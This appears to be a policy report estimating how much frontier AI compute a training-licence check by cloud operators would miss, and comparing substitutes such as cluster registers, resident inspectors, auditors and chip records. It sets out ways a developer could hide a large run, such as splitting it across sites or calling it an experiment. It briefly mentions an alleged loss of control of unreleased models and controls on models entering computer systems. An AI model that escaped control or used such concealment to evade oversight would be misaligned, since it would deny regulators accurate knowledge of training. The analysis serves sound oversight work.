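The regulator would learn little about the largest developers' training runs from a combined total alone. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, 30 times the threshold, whether it used them for one run, many experiments or serving customers. The regulator would have to ask Anthropic to declare each large run and the sites involved, then compare the declarations with every operator's records.

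Pooling records would be harder across borders, because privacy laws differ and governments may not trust each other with the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report on a foreign customer to that customer's own government, if it is an ally and agrees to share some of the information. For wider cooperation, they point to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering. Chinese developers that rent chips in Malaysia or Japan would be much harder to handle, because the governments involved would have to share records with rivals.

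The pool would also have to include figures from companies that run their own clusters. If Google trained a model partly on its own chips and partly on chips rented from SpaceX, SpaceX could independently report the rented part, but the regulator would have to rely on Google's own figures for the rest.

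## How large the gap is under different legal rules

The coverage gap for the same chips can range from zero to 100 percent, depending on whom the law requires to check a training licence. The table applies four possible rules to the 6.13 million H100e that the five best-resourced developers used at the end of 2025. The last column lists the developers that had at least 38,000 H100e outside the check, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

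| Who must check a licence | Compute missed, million H100e | Coverage gap | Developers able to do a large run unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies, for foreign customers only | 6.13 | 100% | All five |
| Cloud companies, for every outside customer | 3.10 | 51% | Google, Meta and SpaceX |
| Only cloud companies that own no part of the developer | 4.3–6.0 | 70–98% | All five |
| Everyone that runs a large cluster, including for its own use | About 0 on paper | About 0% on paper | None on paper, but Google, Meta and SpaceX would check themselves |

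The 100 percent and zero figures follow from the wording of the rules, so better chip counts would hardly change them. The 51 percent figure depends on uncertain estimates, which put it between roughly 42 and 60 percent.

No training licence of this kind exists yet. The closest real texts have other purposes, mainly export control, cybersecurity and reporting to the government.

### Checks on foreign customers only

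In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require a cloud company to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses they connect from. The company would then verify only foreign customers and any foreign individual who owns at least 25 percent of a customer or has substantial control over it. It would not have to verify an American customer unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of the capacity abroad.

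A cloud company would also have to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Knowledge would include being aware of a high probability or deliberately avoiding the facts. The company would have to report the training run, but it would have to cut off the customer only if the Commerce Secretary ordered it to, after finding that the customer, or many users in the customer's country, had used American clouds for malicious cyber activity.

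All five developers in the estimate belong to US companies, so this rule would not cover any of their compute. That includes Google DeepMind, even though its head office is in London, because Google supplies its chips internally and the proposal covers only products "offered to a consumer".

The rule would cover a larger share of Chinese developers' compute. Around the start of 2026, Chinese companies had about 1.0 million of their 2.8 million H100e abroad. Even if American clouds ran all of the capacity abroad, about 64 percent of Chinese compute would stay outside the check. Adding the Chinese total to the five US developers' compute gives a combined gap of at least 89 percent. The true figure would be higher because some of the foreign data centers belong to Asian companies. The proposal also excludes the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, so it might not cover capacity that Oracle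 sold through a Malaysian subsidiary.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted. The entry uses a copy of the text from March 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. The legal basis has also weakened, because the reporting of training runs rests on Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rest on a separate order from January 2021, during his first term.

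### The export rule of November 2026

The foreign-customer rule closest to being law is the export control that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The new rule leaves much of that position in place and regulates the chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

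"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 34 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so no Chinese company could train a frontier model on a cluster that small in a useful time. The rule also counts "linked data centers" (sites that share work over a network) together, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading one job over several buildings. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

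Because the rule applies to the chips themselves, it seems to cover a cluster that a Chinese company runs for itself in Malaysia as well as one that it rents there. A rule that applied only to cloud companies would miss the cluster the company runs for itself. But the rule requires a licence for moving hardware, and its stated aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. The rule does not restrict training by OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American developer.

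Two bills in Congress have the same limit. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips directly (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). It covers only access by foreign persons, leaves the choice of countries and chips to the department, and was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026)). The milder Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)).

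### Checks on every outside customer

Extending the check to American customers would cut the gap from 100 to 51 percent, because it would cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute and the small part of Meta's compute that Meta rents. Heim and colleagues recommend this step. They want cloud companies to record and validate domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, with verification and enforcement added later.

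Under the 2024 proposal, cloud companies would collect the same basic details from all customers, so they would already have much of what they need to check American customers. But the proposal relies on emergency powers against foreign threats, so a duty to check Americans would probably need a new law.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) argues that controls on cloud services are preferable to controls on chips, because a government has little control over a chip once it has been exported, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. The paper recommended identity checks above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and refusals only for specific entities of concern. The November 2026 rule instead covers every company from the listed countries.

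Heim and Egan also argue that the US government benefits if developers keep renting, because the cloud is a "useful chokepoint", and that controls should disrupt the market as little as possible. In 2023 they thought the cost of building data centers was already pushing frontier developers towards the cloud. That view held up well through 2025, when the rented share probably rose.

Their argument also shows a weakness in the rule, because its coverage depends on a business decision that developers can reverse. If a licence check took weeks, or revealed to a rival when a large run was about to start, OpenAI and Anthropic would have one more reason to operate their own chips. On the end-2025 figures, each 10% of their compute that the two companies moved in-house would add almost five percentage points to the gap.

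### Only operators with no stake in the developer

A stricter law might require the check to come from a company that owns no part of the developer. This would address Heim and colleagues' concern that a provider and a developer with close ties might collude. None of the US texts above contains such a requirement.

At the end of 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and both own shares in it. Disqualifying them would add Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e to the 3.10 million in-house and raise the gap to 70 percent. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so the rest depends on how much of OpenAI's compute came from Microsoft. If *s* is that share, the gap is

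(3.10 + 1.19 + 1.74 × *s*) / 6.13

The gap would be 84 percent if Microsoft supplied half of OpenAI's compute and 93 percent if it supplied four-fifths. OpenAI doesn't publish Microsoft's share, but Microsoft was its main supplier for years, so half or more seems likely. Even a very small share would put OpenAI on the list of developers outside the check, since just over 2 percent of its fleet comes to 38,000 H100e.

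The law would have to say how large a stake in a customer disqualifies a supplier from checking that customer. The 2024 proposal uses a 25 percent threshold to decide which individuals count as owners of a customer. If a licensing law applied the same threshold to suppliers, Google could still check Anthropic, assuming its reported stake of about 14 percent is right. That threshold seems too high, because a 14 percent stake was worth more than all of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google.

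The law would also need a rule for subcontracts. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller clouds, so CoreWeave may run machines that OpenAI rents from Microsoft. The gap would be smaller if the law treated CoreWeave as the operator than if it treated Microsoft as the operator.

An ownership test can also approve a supplier that is far from neutral. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and earns more than a billion dollars a month from it, yet SpaceX would qualify as Anthropic's independent checker if it owned no Anthropic shares. Applying SpaceX's first contract with Anthropic, for an estimated 520,000 H100e, to the end-2025 fleet would lower the gap under this rule by about eight points. Excluding rivals as well would rule out Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX for almost any frontier developer, leaving companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend heavily on a few AI customers.

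### Everyone that runs a large cluster

A law can avoid the question of who is a customer by placing the duty on whoever has the hardware, as Executive Order 14110 did for reporting. The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data center, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI, as quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. A company had to report such a cluster whether it rented the chips out or used them itself.

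The order didn't state the number format, and DatacenterDynamics pointed out the ambiguity at the time. It changes the threshold by a factor of two:

10<sup>20</sup> / (1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 51,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic

10<sup>20</sup> / (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic

Both numbers are higher than the 38,000 H100s that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. A developer could therefore use a cluster too small to report for a run that reached the order's threshold for models, though the developer would still have had to report the model. El Capitan, the US government's largest working machine for such a run, would have fallen just below the cluster threshold, at about 0.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic.

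The words "single data center" create another loophole, because two sites of 40,000 H100s each would both fall below the threshold even if a developer linked them and trained one model on all 80,000. Google was already training its main models across several data centers when the order came out. The "linked data centers" wording in the November 2026 export rule would suit a licensing law better.

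In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to implement the reporting requirement. It would have covered US companies "acquiring or possessing" large clusters as well as those developing large models, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The proposal kept the 10<sup>20</sup> threshold but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second (Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024)). It mainly implemented Executive Order 14110, and it lost that basis when the order was revoked in January 2025.

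If a licensing law used the same approach with a lower threshold, a company would be legally responsible for the check on nearly all of the 6.13 million H100e. Some small sites might remain outside the law, such as those that made up the last 61,000 H100e of SpaceXAI's compute, which is 1 percent of the 6.13 million.

For the 3.10 million H100e in-house, however, the developer or its parent would be the responsible company. This self-check would have some value, because false records would expose the company and the employees who signed them to penalties. Banks also have internal staff who can block a transaction. But the share of compute with an outside operator would be the same as if the law covered only cloud companies and their customers.

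### How the wording decides the result

Small differences in how a rule defines an operator can determine whether the check covers entire fleets. The 2024 cloud proposal covers a product "offered to a consumer", which excludes everything Google does for itself. It includes dedicated bare-metal servers, so it would cover Amazon's campus for Anthropic. The reporting proposal uses the phrase "acquiring or possessing" a cluster, which covers Google as well and could also cover a financing vehicle that buys chips but never runs them.

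Heim and colleagues include companies that mostly supply themselves, but they focus on firms that both own and operate data centers. A law that copied this focus would be hard to apply to Anthropic's newest sites, where a financing vehicle may own the chips, a landlord may own the building, and Anthropic or a contractor may run the machines. Possibly no company there would meet that definition. It would be safer to define the operator as the company that can see a computing job and stop it, and to give a developer in that position the same duties as a cloud company.

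Most published drafts of international agreements place the check somewhere other than the compute provider. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two require providers to know their customers. Under those two, the gap depends on how "provider" is defined. It would be 51 percent if the word meant companies that sell compute to others, and near zero on paper if it also covered companies that supply themselves. The draft agreement on artificial superintelligence requires the developer to get approval, so the duty is the same on rented and in-house chips. None of these drafts is in force.

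### Three scenarios for the 51 percent

A law that covers every outside customer is the most realistic version of operator-based enforcement, so the scenarios here test how stable its gap is. They are not forecasts. Each starts from the end-2025 figures and changes one thing.

The gap falls to 46 percent if Colossus 1 counts as rented, which it has been since SpaceX leased it to Anthropic in May 2026.

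In the second, rented compute grows fourfold and in-house compute threefold. These are the rates that Epoch AI expected for OpenAI and Anthropic and for the world as a whole in 2026. The gap becomes

(3 × 3.10) / (3 × 3.10 + 4 × 3.02) ≈ 43%

The earlier projection of 40 percent for the end of 2026 was lower because it also accounted for contracts under which SpaceX rents compute to others and Meta rents it from others.

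The third scenario treats Anthropic's directly leased chips as in-house. Anthropic had no such sites at the end of 2025, but leases from Broadcom make up 31 percent of the spending in its draft prospectus. If Anthropic had run 31 percent of its end-2025 compute itself, the gap would have been

(3.10 + 0.31 × 1.19) / 6.13 ≈ 57%

The last row of the table combines the changes. It starts with the growth scenario, moves Colossus 1 to the rented side, and assumes that Anthropic itself runs the 1.4 million H100e of TPUs planned for 2026.

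| Scenario | In-house, million H100e | Total, million H100e | Coverage gap | Developers outside the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 3.10 | 6.13 | 51% | 3 |
| Colossus 1 counted as rented | 2.82 | 6.13 | 46% | 3 |
| Rented compute grows fourfold, in-house threefold | 9.31 | 21.4 | 43% | 3 |
| Anthropic runs 31 percent of its compute | 3.47 | 6.13 | 57% | 4 |
| All three changes, with 1.4 million H100e run by Anthropic | 10.4 | 21.4 | 49% | 4 |

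With all three changes, the gap returns almost to its original size. The third change is the least certain, because it depends on who runs the machines at sites whose contracts are not public. If contractors run them and the law covers contractors, the gap in the combined scenario falls to about 42 percent.

### Counting developers instead of chips

If a licence is meant to stop a dangerous training run, one developer that can carry out such a run unchecked may be enough to defeat that purpose. The last column of the scenario table supports this objection to relying on the percentages. Renting out Colossus 1 reduced the gap by five percentage points, but SpaceX kept about 340,000 H100e of its end-2025 compute. That would be enough to repeat its Grok 4 run, the largest of 2025 with a published estimate, in less than two months.

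A small change in compute can also change how many developers are able to do a large run unchecked. If OpenAI had run 38,000 H100e itself at the end of 2025, that number would have risen from three to four, while the gap measured by compute would have risen by only 0.6 percentage points.

A check on outside customers would miss about ten organisations if we count those outside the sample of five as well. Microsoft and Amazon certainly have enough chips in their own data centers. Tesla did too in September 2025, when it reported 120,000 H100e of training compute, although it uses them for cars and robots. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent probably have enough inside China, and the US Energy Department has El Capitan. DeepSeek would be another if it completed its planned site in Inner Mongolia. Some large cloud companies, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, also have the chips but don't train frontier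 models.

Such a count also has problems, because it treats a developer with 40,000 chips the same as one with a million and changes with the size of the training run. For a run five times as large as Grok 4's, a developer would need about 956,000 H100e for 90 days. Of the five developers, only Google DeepMind had that much in-house compute at the end of 2025. Meta's AI division fell slightly short and would have needed about 95 days. A higher licensing threshold therefore leaves fewer developers outside the check, though Google and Meta could also reassign chips from their other businesses.

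How serious the objection is depends on what the licence is for. Under a ban on runs above some size, such as the one in the draft superintelligence agreement, a single violation could cause the disaster the agreement is meant to prevent, so the number of unchecked developers is the better measure. If the licence mainly ensures that developers assess risks and protect their models from theft, every licensed run helps somewhat, so the share of compute is more informative.

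A developer with no outside operator to check it would not necessarily train without a licence. Google, Meta and SpaceX are large public companies with employees who could report a violation and assets that a court could seize. An outside operator is a second safeguard if the developer is willing to break the law. OpenAI and Anthropic could fairly complain that they had to pass this check while three competitors with about half of the group's compute did not.

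## Overseeing clusters that have no outside operator

If no outside company runs a cluster, a regulator has to get information from the developer, from people it sends into the developer's offices and data centers, or from what outsiders can measure. For a few large American companies, a register of clusters combined with resident inspectors could probably replace most of what a cloud operator would do. These substitutes are much weaker for clusters that governments run and for clusters in other countries.

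### Duties on the developer

The simplest substitute is to require developers themselves to apply for the licence, wherever their chips are, and to punish those that don't. The regulator then sees whatever the developer submits, such as the planned size of the run and a risk assessment. The rule covers both in-house and rented compute, as long as the developer is within the country's jurisdiction. It fails when a developer hides a run or understates its size, because nobody else has to report the run.

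Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would put duties on developers, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas a training licence would apply earlier. Under the Act, a developer could complete a training run of any size before asking for approval, and might never have to ask if it kept the model for its own use.

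The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closer to regulating training. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so the clause might support a cap on training runs. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for six consecutive 90-day runs. Only the power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards.

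Hashim and colleagues do not mention any duty that the three bills would place on companies that run data centers. On their account, Amazon would not have to ask whether Anthropic had approval, and Google would not have to ask Google DeepMind. Developers that rent clusters and developers that run their own would therefore be in the same position, since neither would face an outside check.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Cloud companies have a similar power and can stop a run that the customer wants to continue. A developer that runs its own chips can already shut its systems down, so the question is who could make it do so.

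### Registering large clusters

A register would give the regulator a list of clusters, with their locations and operators. Operators would have to register, including developers that run their own clusters, as under the revoked US executive order of 2023. A register can also cover government laboratories, unless the law exempts them. It wouldn't show which jobs the chips are running.

One current bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). These reports would at least help a licensing authority find the sites, but the threshold is too high for the purpose. If it refers to IT power, a site just below it could hold about 60,000 H100e of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which could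 perform 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. El Capitan, which draws about 35 megawatts, would not have to report either.

Annual reports would also come too late. A cluster that opened just after one deadline could finish four 90-day runs before the next. A licensing register would have to require notice before a cluster starts work and whenever its operator or main user changes, as happened at Colossus 1.

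### Inspectors and evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. In September, Schiff had already called for "truly independent monitors" within the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes resident examiners like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

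Testing a model shows what it can do, but not how much compute went into it or whether the company is training another one in a different building. To check compliance with a training licence, an inspector would need records from the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, and a way to verify them.

One way is to pick chips at random and look at what they are doing. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs 38,000, or 1.1 percent of them. If an inspector checks *n* chips while the run is under way, and all chips count equally, the chance of finding at least one that belongs to it is

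1 − (1 − 0.011)<sup>n</sup>

If an inspector samples 100 chips, the chance of picking at least one used in the run is about 67 percent, and with 270 chips it is 95 percent. That is very little work for so large a fleet. The method depends on a complete list of chips to sample from, which is the best argument for having a register as well. The inspector must also recognise the run, which the company could call an experiment or a new advertising model. An inspector with a legal right to read code and question engineers would be better able to do this than a cloud company.

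Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook, a familiar problem in banking. They can also only go where the law lets them, so they would miss any site the company never declared.

### Outside auditors

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the companies promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

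The coverage gap in the end-2025 estimate consists of in-house compute run by Google, Meta and SpaceX, all of which have agreed to an auditor. Microsoft and Amazon have not agreed to one, and *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they attended the September signing of the underlying accord but did not sign it. Their own model development therefore falls outside the arrangement.

It isn't clear that the auditors will look at compute. Their task is to "monitor model safety", and the planned controls concern how models behave, such as whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

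An auditor could check a company's compute use by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they were available, then comparing the result with the chip-hours the company had logged for its projects. An unlogged run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would leave a gap of more than 80 million H100-hours, which would be easy to spot in the records of a single cluster but harder to spot in those of a fleet as large as Google's. The auditor would normally find the gap only after the run was over, whereas an outside operator could have stopped it partway through.

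In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". That seems a fair description of the December pledges, under which each company hires its own auditor.

### Records of chip sales and locations

Chip makers know how many chips they ship and to whom. If they had to report this to a regulator, the regulator could check whether a company's register entry was roughly complete without relying on the company. The reports would also show purchases by governments and foreign companies, at least when they buy openly.

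The records become less reliable after the first sale. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to the company. If the seller and the government can't agree on where one customer's chips are, a register based on sales alone will miss many chips. The 3.4 million H100e whose owners were mostly unidentified at the end of 2025 could fill almost 90 clusters of 38,000 H100e each.

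A server at a known place could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond or less means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had left for China. It would add little at Google or Meta, whose data centers are in well-known places and which can switch chips to different work without moving them. Meta could reassign 38,000 H100e from advertising to training without changing any sales or location record.

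### Satellite images and power data

Anyone can buy satellite images, and researchers already use them to follow the construction of large data centers. Electricity companies know how much power each customer draws from the grid. Together, these sources can reveal an unregistered site, often months before it opens. Both can be used without the developer's cooperation, and satellite images can also be used without the host country's.

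Satellite images and electricity meters are poor tools for identifying training runs. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on GB200s needs about 31 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is about 2 percent of the 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity SpaceX had in June 2026. Repeating Grok 4's training would take 160 megawatts, or 11 percent. Power from gas turbines on the site doesn't pass through the electricity company's meter, and a developer that moves into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis, makes fewer changes that satellites can detect.

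The table compares the six substitutes from the point of view of a country that wants to enforce the licence.

| Substitute | Company-run clusters at home | State-run clusters at home | Clusters abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the developer | Full legal reach, but the regulator depends on honest applications | Only if the government binds itself | Needs a treaty or the other country's law, except for the country's own companies |
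| Register of clusters | Good for size and location | Good for civilian machines; military ones are probably exempt | Needs a treaty |
| Resident inspectors | Best view of individual runs | Possible, but not independent of the state | Needs a treaty |
| Outside auditors | Useful, mostly after the fact | Little help with classified work | Depends on the company |
| Chip records | Show the size of a fleet, not its use | Same, except for secret purchases | Partial, because of smuggling and foreign-made chips |
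| Satellite and power data | Show sites, not runs | Same, unless the site is disguised | Satellites show sites; power data are harder to get |

### Whether the gap matters if the companies are few

One can argue from this that the coverage gap is a minor problem. Operator-based enforcement is attractive when there are too many developers for a regulator to watch. But the developers with large in-house clusters are few, rich and well known, so a regulator can deal with them directly. Sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act made a similar point about frontier regulation in general. Representative Scott Franklin said the bill would focus only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

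Cost is no obstacle to using inspectors. A team of 50 at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year per company, and SpaceX spent about a thousand times that on AI compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The lack of an outside operator is also not a great loss, since operators often have a financial stake in the developer and have trouble telling training from other work. A good inspector would have no such stake and could tell them apart.

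Regulators can have legal authority over developers that run their own clusters, so the roughly half of compute outside rented cloud capacity need not be beyond regulation. But regulating developers directly loses a second source of information. A cloud company keeps billing records that the developer renting its chips doesn't control, whereas the scheduler logs, power readings and list of sites for in-house clusters all come from the company under inspection.

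Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector would catch a concealed run 70 percent of the time and a cloud company 50 percent. If the two are independent, a run on rented chips escapes both with a probability of

0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

and a run on in-house chips escapes the inspector with a probability of 30 percent. The true difference could be smaller, since whatever fools the inspector might fool the cloud company too. But to hide a run on rented chips, a developer has to deceive a second company or persuade it to lie. In-house, it needs only the silence of its own staff.

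How much this matters depends on how candid developers are. In their letter, ARI and its allies allege that AI companies have not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter comes from campaigners and gives no details, so it is weak evidence about any particular company, but it concerns unreleased models, which a training licence also deals with.

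Data on chip sales and grid power can supply part of the missing second source, because they come from other companies. Outsiders can use them to confirm the size of a fleet, but not how a company divides it, since 38,000 H100e is only about 1 percent of the chips Google had running and well within the error of any outside estimate. The case for direct regulation therefore depends on inspectors who can examine running chips without notice. No law in force provides for this yet, though the SAFE AI Act's evaluators might do it if the final law gave them access to clusters as well as models.

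### Clusters that governments run

The argument about a few visible companies doesn't help with state-owned systems. A government can license, register and inspect its own laboratories, but it would be checking itself. Commerce Department evaluators have little chance of stopping a project that the Energy Department and the president both want. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have the Energy Department's national laboratories, along with the defence and intelligence agencies, help decide how hazardous a model is. These bodies have the expertise, but some of the laboratories also run the government's largest AI machines.

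Domestic checks of this kind may satisfy the country's own citizens, through its courts and legislature, but they give other governments almost no assurance. An international licence would need foreign or treaty inspectors on the site, and a government would be especially reluctant to admit them to a nuclear weapons laboratory such as Lawrence Livermore.

Governments could agree to do large training runs only at civilian sites open to inspection, and to keep the machines at closed sites small. A machine with 9,400 H100e would need a year to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a limit around that size would leave little to inspect at the closed sites. El Capitan is almost five times as large, so the United States would have to exempt it, open it to inspection or give it up.
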